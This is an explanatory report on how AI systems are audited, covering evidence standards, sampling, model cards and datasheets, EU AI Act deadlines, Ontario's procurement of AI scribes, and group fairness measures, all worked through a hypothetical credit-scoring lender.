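# Auditing AI Systems: Evidence of Bias, Drift and Human Review

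## What an audit is and when a record counts as evidence

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that other people can rely on. The auditor compares what the organisation being audited (the auditee) states about the system with evidence of what the system and the people around it did. Such audits cover AI that scores loan applications, ranks job candidates or reads medical scans, and regulators, company boards and customers all have reasons to want one. The evidence comes mainly from documents about the system, tests for bias, monitoring for changes after launch, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and records of human review.

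*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based, and distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. Transparency means that information about a system's design and use is available. Explainability means that a person can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Auditability means that the system and the processes around it can be independently assessed against set standards, which is possible even when the system is not explainable. Even if nobody can say why a neural network gave one applicant such a low score, an auditor can still establish which version of the model scored the application, whether one group was refused at a higher rate, and whether a person opened the file before the refusal was sent.

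### A lender and its policy

A hypothetical consumer lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The software company is the developer, and the lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions. Over the past year the lender refused 6,000 applications. Its policy has one sentence about overseeing the model: "We test our AI for bias, monitor it monthly and have a person check every refusal before we send it."

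That sentence contains three claims, which are statements by the auditee about the facts. To check a claim, an auditor needs a criterion, which is the rule, policy or threshold to compare the facts against. The auditor also needs evidence, which is the information used to draw a conclusion.

The claim about human review includes its own criterion. Someone must check every refusal before the letter goes out, so each case either meets the rule or breaks it. The claim about bias has no usable criterion, because the lender does not say which groups it compares, how it measures a difference between them, or how large a difference it would tolerate. If the lender can choose these after seeing the results, almost any result will pass. The auditor therefore has to set the criterion before opening the results, using discrimination law, the lender's internal standards or, if neither provides one, a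 written agreement with whoever commissioned the audit.

For the bias claim, the auditor would then want the date of each test, the version of the model, the number of applicants in each group and the raw results, in enough detail to recalculate the figures. Records of what the lender did after a bad result matter as much. A test that the developer ran on another bank's applicants before the sale does not show how the model treats this lender's applicants.

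If the lender monitored monthly, there should be twelve reports for the year. Each needs a creation date, the quantities measured, the baseline (the data or results, fixed at a stated time, with which later measurements are compared) and the level at which the lender had decided to act. The auditor also has to decide what "monitor" means in the policy. A dashboard may update every month without anyone opening it, and whether that satisfies the policy depends on whether the lender promised only to calculate the measurements or also to have someone read them.

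To audit human review, the auditor starts with a complete list of refusals, preferably from the system that sends the letters rather than the team that does the checking. For each refusal, the auditor needs the time of the model's score, the time a named reviewer opened the file, what the reviewer could see, the decision, and the time the letter was sent. The order of these times shows whether the reviewer opened the file before the letter was sent. It is harder to establish that the reviewer checked the file, because a reviewer can produce the same click in the log after reading it carefully or not reading it at all.

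### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Financial auditors have the most developed rules on when information is good enough to support a conclusion. Their standard is ISA 500, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national regulators publish in their own editions with largely the same text. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the edition from Ireland's audit supervisor, defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion. This includes information that contradicts the managers' account and sometimes the absence of information, as when managers refuse to give a statement the auditor has requested.

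The evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means relevant and reliable. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when each item is of better quality, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Suppose the lender's software writes "reviewed" in the log whenever a file closes, whoever closes it. Even if the auditor collected all 6,000 entries, they would show only that 6,000 files had closed.

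A record can be reliable without being relevant, and vice versa. A genuine, carefully produced bias report on a model that the lender retired last spring is reliable but has little relevance to its current model. A spreadsheet of review decisions that the team typed up from memory the week before the audit is relevant but unreliable.

Most evidence in an AI audit comes from the auditee's own systems, and ISA 500 requires the auditor to judge whether such information is reliable enough for the purpose. Where necessary, this includes obtaining evidence that it is accurate and complete and considering whether it is precise and detailed enough. At the lender, the auditor would check completeness by comparing the number of refusals in the review log with the number of letters sent. If the log holds 5,400 entries and the post room sent 6,000 letters, 600 refusals have no record of review, which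 reading the log alone would not reveal. To check accuracy, the auditor must trace individual entries back to the original files. If the log records the date but not the time of each review, it is not detailed enough to show whether a review came before a letter sent the same day.

When two sources disagree, the auditor has to decide what further work would resolve the disagreement and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. When sources of different kinds agree, the auditor ordinarily gains more assurance than from each item alone. That gain depends on the sources being independent, so two reports drawn from one database provide little more assurance than one. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) also distinguish who could have altered a record from what the record covers, since a tamper-proof log may still omit half the cases.

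Electronic records may also be deleted before an audit begins, so an auditor who arrives at the lender in December may find that the January files are gone. Under ISA 500, an auditor may need to ask the auditee to keep certain data, or do the work while the data still exist. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule removed the conversation data related to an incident before anyone investigated.

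ISA 500 governs audits of financial statements, so an AI auditor follows it by analogy. On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) released a draft revision that redefines audit evidence to suit digital records and strengthens the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board preferred general principles to rules for particular technologies. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the fourth quarter of 2027, so the existing definitions will remain in place until at least then.

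### Asking, inspecting, observing and redoing

An auditor can ask staff what they do, inspect the records, watch the work, or redo it independently. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the British edition of ISA 500, describes limitations of these methods that suggest asking is the weakest and redoing the work is the strongest, though ISA 500 itself does not rank them.

Inquiry, or asking people what they do, takes little effort and may reveal a problem, but it does not ordinarily provide enough evidence on its own that a problem is absent or that a safeguard worked. If a reviewer at the lender admits that the team skips the check when the queue is long, the auditor has learned something important, whereas an assurance that the team always checks only repeats what is in the policy.

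Most audits rely mainly on inspecting records, because inspection can cover a whole year. Its reliability depends on where the records came from and, for internal records, on the controls over how they were produced. Before trusting the review log, the auditor has to find out what causes an entry to be created and who can edit it afterwards.

Observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when watched, for example by reading a file they would otherwise skip. But the auditor can see things that no log records, such as the screen displaying the model's recommendation in red before the reviewer has read any of the application. Observation should clearly not rank above inspection as evidence for a claim about "every refusal" over a year, but it probably should for a claim about what a check consists of.

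In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the auditee carried out. This goes further than recalculation, which only checks the arithmetic. To recalculate the lender's bias test, the auditor takes the lender's table of approvals by group and works out the rates again. To reperform it, the auditor goes back to the individual decisions, assigns applicants to groups again and runs the whole test. To reperform human review, a qualified person could decide a set of refused applications again without seeing the earlier outcome. Reperformance is strong evidence of what a proper check would have found, but weaker evidence that the lender made the check at the time. If the lender supplied an incomplete extract of its data, the auditor's new test will have the same gap.

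Two further methods in the standard are useful as cross-checks. External confirmation is a written reply from a third party, such as the developer confirming which version of the model it delivered and when. Analytical procedures test whether figures are plausible together. For example, if the review team recorded 500 hours on its timesheets for the year and reviewed 6,000 refusals, it spent an average of five minutes on each. That average doesn't prove a breach, but it can help the auditor decide what to examine next.

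### Design and operating effectiveness

A safeguard can fail because it was badly designed or because nobody carried it out, so auditors run two separate tests. They test design effectiveness by asking whether the safeguard would achieve its purpose if people followed it, and operating effectiveness by asking whether it worked in practice over a period.

At the lender, a review screen that displays only the model's score would be a failure of design, since even a diligent reviewer would have nothing to check the score against. A well-made screen that nobody used in August, when half the team was on leave, would be a failure of operation. It makes sense to examine design first, because a useless check achieves nothing even when staff carry it out perfectly. Policy documents, flow charts and training courses are evidence of design but not of operation. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach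 at the credit agency Equifax, where investigators found that the company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

The same paper lists control tests, procedures that check whether a safeguard works, for companies that develop the most capable AI models. These companies publish safety frameworks that set out the capabilities at which they would add protections or hold back a model. The auditor looks for documented cases where the company halted or materially changed a development or release decision because of its framework. The auditor also searches board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. Other tests compare release decisions with the company's numerical risk limits, or use cryptography to check that the deployed model is the one the company evaluated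 for safety.

Looking for occasions when a rule changed an outcome is a good test because a company cannot easily pass it with paperwork about its intentions. If a framework has never stopped a release, the company may not be applying it, or no model may have come near its limits yet. The auditor therefore needs to know how many times models reached a limit, as well as how many releases the framework stopped. If no model has crossed a limit, the framework is untested. If four models crossed a limit and the company released them all on schedule with no added protection, the framework did not operate.

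The same test applies to the lender. An auditor would ask whether any monthly report led to a change in the model, how many of the 6,000 proposed refusals reviewers turned into approvals, and how many more they should have. If reviewers reversed none, the lender would need to explain why, although this would not prove that they accepted the model's output without checking it. The version check also applies, because a bias test on version 3 is poor evidence about version 4. Gomez and colleagues offer all of these as examples for future audits and do not report results from applying them, so how often companies would pass is unknown.

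### How many cases to examine

Operating effectiveness usually has to be judged from a sample, and the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the share of refusals that broke the rule. A refusal drawn at random complies with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all comply with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is what remains:

P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

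If 5% of refusals broke the rule and the auditor draws 59, the chance of finding no violations is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. The auditor will therefore find at least one about 95% of the time. Auditors usually draw 59 because 58 cases would give a 94.9% chance, just short of 95%.

| Share of cases that break the rule | Chance that 59 random cases include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
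| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.2% | 59 |
| 2% | 69.6% | 149 |
| 1% | 44.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives the most that an auditor can conclude from a clean sample. The 95% upper bound is the violation rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

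*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With zero violations in 59 cases, the bound is about 5%, and with zero in 300 it is about 1%. The approximation 3/*n* is loose for very small samples. With six cases it gives 50%, while the exact bound is 39%.

The lender's 59 clean files are compatible with nearly 5% of refusals, or almost 300 people, having gone unchecked, so they do not establish that a person checked every refusal. A single unchecked refusal, however, would be enough to disprove that claim. Finding one among the 59 would also raise the upper bound on the rate of unchecked refusals to about 7.8%.

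The formula assumes random draws from the full population. If the lender's managers choose the files, or if the list omits refusals that skipped the review queue, the result does not apply to the cases that matter most. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the auditor can recognise a violation from the file only half the time, the chance of finding at least one in 59 files, at a true rate of 5%, falls from 95% to about 78%. Drawing without replacement from a finite list raises the chance a little, and noticeably once the sample is a large part of the list. The monthly monitoring needs no sampling because there are twelve reports and the auditor can read them all.

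### Audits and evaluations

An evaluation measures how a system performs, while an audit compares facts with a criterion to support a conclusion about the auditee. A fairness test score becomes audit evidence once an auditor has established that the test used the right model and suitable data, and that some threshold applied.

Much of the work called auditing stops at measurement. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits that go beyond the model to examine its connections with other components, users and systems. They compared these with audits in aerospace, where auditors are independent and external, follow a standard or certification framework, and test for faults at the level where the faults arise. The 58 documents met the requirement about level because the reviewers had selected them for it, but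 most fell short on the others. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The reviewers conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

That conclusion covers one branch of a mostly academic literature, and about two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. It does not establish what commercial auditors do under contract. Gomez and colleagues also dispute the requirement for an outsider, arguing that an internal team can be independent if it reports straight to the board. They still found a similar gap at frontier AI companies in late 2025: outside groups tested models for specific dangerous capabilities, but there was little evidence of assurance over governance or compliance with the companies'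 own safety frameworks.

The lender's policy covers a process that includes the model, the reviewers and the timing of a letter. A developer's accuracy and fairness scores describe only the model, and no test of the model alone can establish whether the whole process worked.

### What the law requires, and when

Legal duties to produce such evidence are being introduced unevenly. New York City already requires employers to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

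The broadest set of duties is in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, according to the National Law Review, and the duties for it were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing conformity were both late.

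The amending regulation also extends to deployers, including the lender, the permission to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. When the EU's AI Office directly supervises a company, it may appoint outside auditors, order the company to retain data and documents, and impose fines for incorrect or misleading information.

A large exemption also covers systems already in use. If the lender puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. An auditor who visits the lender in 2028 may therefore have to work from discrimination law and the lender's own policy. The auditor will need dated records of every change to the model even to establish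 that the exemption applies.

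## Model cards, datasheets and vendors' assurances

The lender bought its credit-scoring model, so most of what it knows about how the model was built and tested comes from the developer's own documents. A model card describes a trained model, a datasheet describes a dataset, and a system card describes a whole AI product, including the safeguards around the model. Vendors also answer questionnaires and sign declarations when they bid for a contract. An auditor treats each statement in these documents as a claim and tries to trace it to a test report, a dataset version and a date.

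### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record with each model. Serious errors in commercial systems had come to light only after people encountered them. For example, Joy Buolamwini found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face, and she later helped document much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. The proposal borrowed from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender since 1998.

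Model cards apply the same idea to software by reporting results for each group and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues show why combinations are needed with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

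The template has nine sections. The right-hand column below adds what an auditor would ask for to check each one.

| Section | What the developer states | What an auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Proof that this is the version in use |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope | Records of what the deployer uses it for |
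| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Reasons for leaving any group out |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty | The threshold the deployer applies |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | The exact dataset version |
| Training data | The same details or, failing that, the mix of groups | A check for records that also appear in the test data |
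| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Individual predictions, to recalculate the results |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Records that someone took those steps |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | What the deployer did about each |

The model card template is voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may be unable to describe its training data, and they do not expect it to reveal proprietary methods. Leaving a section blank is therefore a breach only if a contract or law requires the developer to fill it in.

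### Datasheets and system cards

The datasheet comes from electronics, where even a simple capacitor is sold with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data, with questions in seven groups:

- **Motivation:** why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
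- **Composition:** what each record represents, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what is missing, and which groups of people appear.
- **Collection:** how and when the creators obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people concerned consented.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
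- **Uses:** what the data is and is not suitable for.
- **Distribution:** who may have the data, and on what terms.
- **Maintenance:** who corrects and updates it.

Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering the datasheet questions would make dataset creators think about their choices, so they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to fill them in. They also state that a datasheet is not intended to verify or prove what a dataset contains. If a datasheet lists 40% of the records as women's, the auditor still has to count the records to check that figure.

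Both formats predate today's general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports of test results, points out that the model card template has no dedicated place for safety tests, and that datasheets do not bring together a model's results across different tests. The leading AI companies now publish system cards with their major releases, and these are usually much longer than model cards. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic also calls its reports system cards. A typical system card covers the training data in outline, scores on standard tests, tests for dangerous capabilities, red-team results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. As with a model card, the company chooses what to include.

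### Tracing one line

Suppose the model card for the lender's system contains the line "accuracy 94%, no significant difference by sex". The auditor first asks when the developer ran the test and on which version of the model. If the developer tested version 3, which the lender uses, the auditor asks for the test report and the individual predictions, and recalculates the 94%.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turned out right, and it should be compared with a baseline. If 94% of the borrowers in the test data repaid their loans, a model that predicted repayment for everyone would also be 94% accurate. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a test on past borrowers leaves out the applicants it rejected, and the audit is about those rejections. The score may also be too high if some test records were in the training data, since the model may have memorised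 them.

The second half of the line depends on how many men and women were in the test. Suppose there were 1,800 men and 200 women, and the model was right about 1,698 of the men (94.3%) and 182 of the women (91.0%). That makes 1,880 correct predictions out of 2,000, or 94%. The error rates are 5.7% for men and 9.0% for women, so the model was wrong about women roughly 1.6 times as often. The standard test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by its standard error:

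z = (0.9433 − 0.9100) / √(0.94 × 0.06 × (1/1,800 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.88

The usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level is 1.96, so the developer can truthfully write "no significant difference". With ten times as many applicants and the same error rates, *z* would be nearly 6 and the difference would be highly significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about −0.8 to 7.4 percentage points, so the test could not rule out a substantial gap.

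Equal accuracy would not rule out bias either. The model could be wrong equally often about men and women, but its errors could mostly be approvals of men who go on to default and refusals of women who would have repaid. The line also leaves out race, age and disability, so the auditor should ask whether the developer tested for those and, if so, where the results are. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about advanced AI systems rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

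After this work, the auditor might be able to support the much narrower statement that version 3 correctly predicted repayment for 1,880 of 2,000 borrowers whom another bank had approved, and that the test included too few women to rule out an accuracy gap of seven points. Even that statement will go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds. Here, those conditions would include the model version and the score below which the lender refuses an applicant.

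### How much the documents leave out

Many model cards contain too little information for an auditor to begin this kind of tracing. The largest early study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that by January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site had model cards. Of these cards, 376 had safety-specific fields, 183 included words related to bias, and only 106 had a policy on acceptable use. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered, so a deployer cannot assume that a widely used model is well documented.

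These counts probably make the cards look better than they are, because a keyword search counts a warning the same as a test result. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a statement that the model "may generate harmful content", without a test method or any failures the developer observed. An auditor can't trace such a disclaimer to any evidence.

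Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a software tool to extract the documentation for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models into a standard inventory. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, training or reference datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. Almost every inventory had a model description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) went beyond placeholder text.

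Some of these gaps probably arose because the tool missed information that was in the cards. It recorded no performance metrics and no intended use for any of the models, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), an analysis of 100 Hugging Face cards, found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. The samples differ, but not enough to explain the difference between over 90% and zero. The figures for limitations and safety may be too low for the same reason. An auditor who checks documentation with software should read a sample of the original cards before reporting that something is missing.

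For the large AI companies, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 41, against 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The results on testing matter most for an audit:

- Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them.
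- Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM's risk tests were reproducible.
- Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work.
- None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data.

The fall from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence than these counts. The index team introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The number of companies that prepared their own reports also fell, from 14 the year before to seven, and companies that do so score considerably higher.

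Publishing more would help, but Brundage and colleagues argue that it could not be enough for the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels an auditor relies more on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

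### Documentation that the law requires

Under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that contains much of the same information as a model card and a datasheet. It includes the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where the training data came from and how the developer labelled and cleaned it. The developer must also describe the human oversight measures, the accuracy for particular groups of people, the risk management system, changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. For an auditor, the most useful items are the required test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the responsible people.

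When the postponed duties take effect, the developer must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but need not publish it or give it to customers, who are entitled only to shorter instructions for use. If the lender wants its auditor to see the test reports, it should require that access in the purchase contract.

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, created something close to a compulsory model card for health software. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health record systems that supply predictive tools have had to let users see 31 items about each tool, including its intended use, its input data, how the developer assessed its fairness and how well it performed. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement. It remains in force unless a final rule removes it, so an auditor should check for one before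 using the 31 items as a criterion.

### Ontario's medical scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors of these systems, and health-care providers could buy from them starting in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose the vendors. The report also criticised a vendor's bias test of face recognition software.

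The agency selected vendors in two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their systems met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored them out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, excluding bias | 120 | 83 |
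| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Security controls, excluding the two rows below | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | 20 | 7 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Format of notes, including several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |

A presence in Ontario was worth 30% of the points, and accurate notes were worth 4%. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. Accuracy, bias and the security items were worth 123 points together, so a vendor that scored zero on all of them could still have passed with 407.

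To test accuracy, the agency sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. They found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors. Nine systems invented information, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

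Because they come from only two recordings, these figures show how many systems made each kind of error but not how often they would make it in a clinic. They may also be too favourable. Vendors produced the notes offline, and nobody from the agency watched the systems run. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could still have processed a recording several times and sent in the best note. The Auditor General reported this as a risk and did not find that any vendor had done it.

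There was even less evidence on security and bias. Vendors could submit security documents or a timeline for providing them. All 20 declared that they maintained the necessary documents, but 11 provided no independent security report or certificate, and five provided no threat and privacy assessments. When vendors submitted a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor's opinion that covers whether a company's controls work in practice, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. The agency accepted the vendors' word that they stored patient data in Canada. It asked vendors to describe their controls against bias but did not ask for test results, so the average bias score of 6 out of 10 reflects the quality of the descriptions.

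The remaining safeguard was the doctor, whom OntarioMD, which advises doctors on digital tools, told in guidance to review each note. The systems did not have to make doctors confirm that they had done so. If a wrong drug name reached a patient's file, there might be no record of whether the doctor had checked the note. The Auditor General contrasted this with England, where the health service tells its organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest risk class, however, and manufacturers of Class I devices generally declare their own compliance.

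Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements and to require bias test results. It said all current scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report. It agreed with the recommendation to make live demonstrations mandatory but committed only to "consider" them, and it will study whether it is feasible to require confirmation of note review. It refused to give more weight to security, accuracy and bias, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. This is unconvincing because vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they met them.

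### The value of a written claim

The auditors in Ontario could establish all this because the procurement was documented. The agency's own evaluators had noted the invented findings and the wrong drugs, and the score sheets showed how little those errors had lowered the vendors' scores. The statements that the notes were unedited are also useful, although they are not proof. An auditor could run the same recordings through the same versions of the software several times and see whether the submitted notes were typical.

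Model cards are useful for the same reason. Once a developer has written that a model is unsuitable for a certain use, a deployer who buys it for that use cannot easily claim not to have known. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model would use its card to seek a remedy. Written disclosures also let readers notice when a company stops disclosing something. Because the earlier figures were on record, Wan and colleagues could report that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in its 2024 disclosures but not in 2025.

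Developers may also benefit from documenting their models. *What's documented in AI?* reports that adding detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. But pressure to have a card can also lead developers to publish empty ones, as the placeholder descriptions show. The lender can guard against this by attaching the model card to its contract, naming the version it covers, and requiring the developer to supply the underlying test results and issue a new card whenever the model changes.

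## Measuring differences between protected groups

The lender also claims in its policy that it tests the model for bias. A bias test compares results between groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. There are several ways to compare the groups, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions.

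Suppose the lender ran a trial in which it lent to 2,000 applicants regardless of the model's recommendations, then waited to see who repaid. Few lenders would do this, but the trial would provide repayment data on people the model would have refused, which ordinary lending records lack. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The example also assumes that the lender knows each applicant's group, which in practice it often does not.

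| Model's recommendation and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, and the applicant repaid | 720 | 540 |
| Approve, and the applicant defaulted | 80 | 60 |
| Refuse, and the applicant repaid | 80 | 160 |
| Refuse, and the applicant defaulted | 120 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of group fairness come from these eight counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
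|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ everyone in the group | 800/1,000 = 80% | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1 | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 |
| True positive rate | approved and repaid ÷ all who repaid | 720/800 = 90% | 540/700 = 77% |
| False positive rate | approved and defaulted ÷ all who defaulted | 80/200 = 40% | 60/300 = 20% |
| Calibration, approved | approved and repaid ÷ approved | 720/800 = 90% | 540/600 = 90% |
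| Calibration, refused | refused and repaid ÷ refused | 80/200 = 40% | 160/400 = 40% |

A model is calibrated by group if people with the same score repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. This model meets that standard because approved applicants in both groups have a 90% chance of repaying. The lender could truthfully say that its recommendations mean the same thing for everyone, while a consumer group could point out that the model would refuse 23% of the creditworthy people in group B and only 10% of those in group A.

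"Positive" here means the favourable outcome. In fraud detection or criminal justice it usually means that the system flagged someone, so a false positive harms the person instead of helping them. An auditor who compares two reports should check which convention each one uses.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US federal bodies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so Group B's ratio of 0.75 would fail. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has shaped audits of hiring software even though it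 is not the legal standard for discrimination.

One weakness of the impact ratio is that the result depends on whether the auditor compares approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94 and the lender passes comfortably. But the lender refuses 4% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the second group is refused two and a half times as often.

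The rule also ignores the number of people, which a significance test takes into account. The *z* test from the model card example also works for selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, with *s* as the rate for both groups pooled:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

The cut-off is again 1.96. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the impact ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule, but *z* is about 7, so chance is not a believable explanation. With 20 people in each group, of whom the employer selects 10 and 6, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule, but *z* is only about 1.3. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five, or one in three by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better. If the employer had selected two more people from the second group, the ratio would have been exactly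 0.8, which passes.

The ratio measures how large a difference is, and the test measures how easily chance could explain it, so an auditor needs both. A confidence interval for the ratio *r* combines them. Its 95% limits come from

ln *r* ± 1.96 × √((1 − *s*₁)/(*n*₁*s*₁) + (1 − *s*₂)/(*n*₂*s*₂))

For the large groups, the interval is 0.87 to 0.93, so the difference is real but almost certainly too small to violate the four-fifths rule. For the small groups, the interval is 0.27 to 1.34, which is consistent with either severe discrimination against the second group or a moderate preference for it. The interval for the lender's trial is 0.71 to just under 0.80.

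A small sample can also miss a real difference, as the model card's test may have done. If the true rates in two groups are 50% and 40%, an auditor needs nearly 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Many groups and few people

As in the General Motors case, testing each attribute separately can hide a difference between combinations of attributes. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each of four groups and approves 60% of the white men, 80% of the white women, 80% of the Black men and 60% of the Black women. The approval rate is 70% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the impact ratio is 1 by both sex and race. But the impact ratio for Black women compared with Black men or white women is 0.75.

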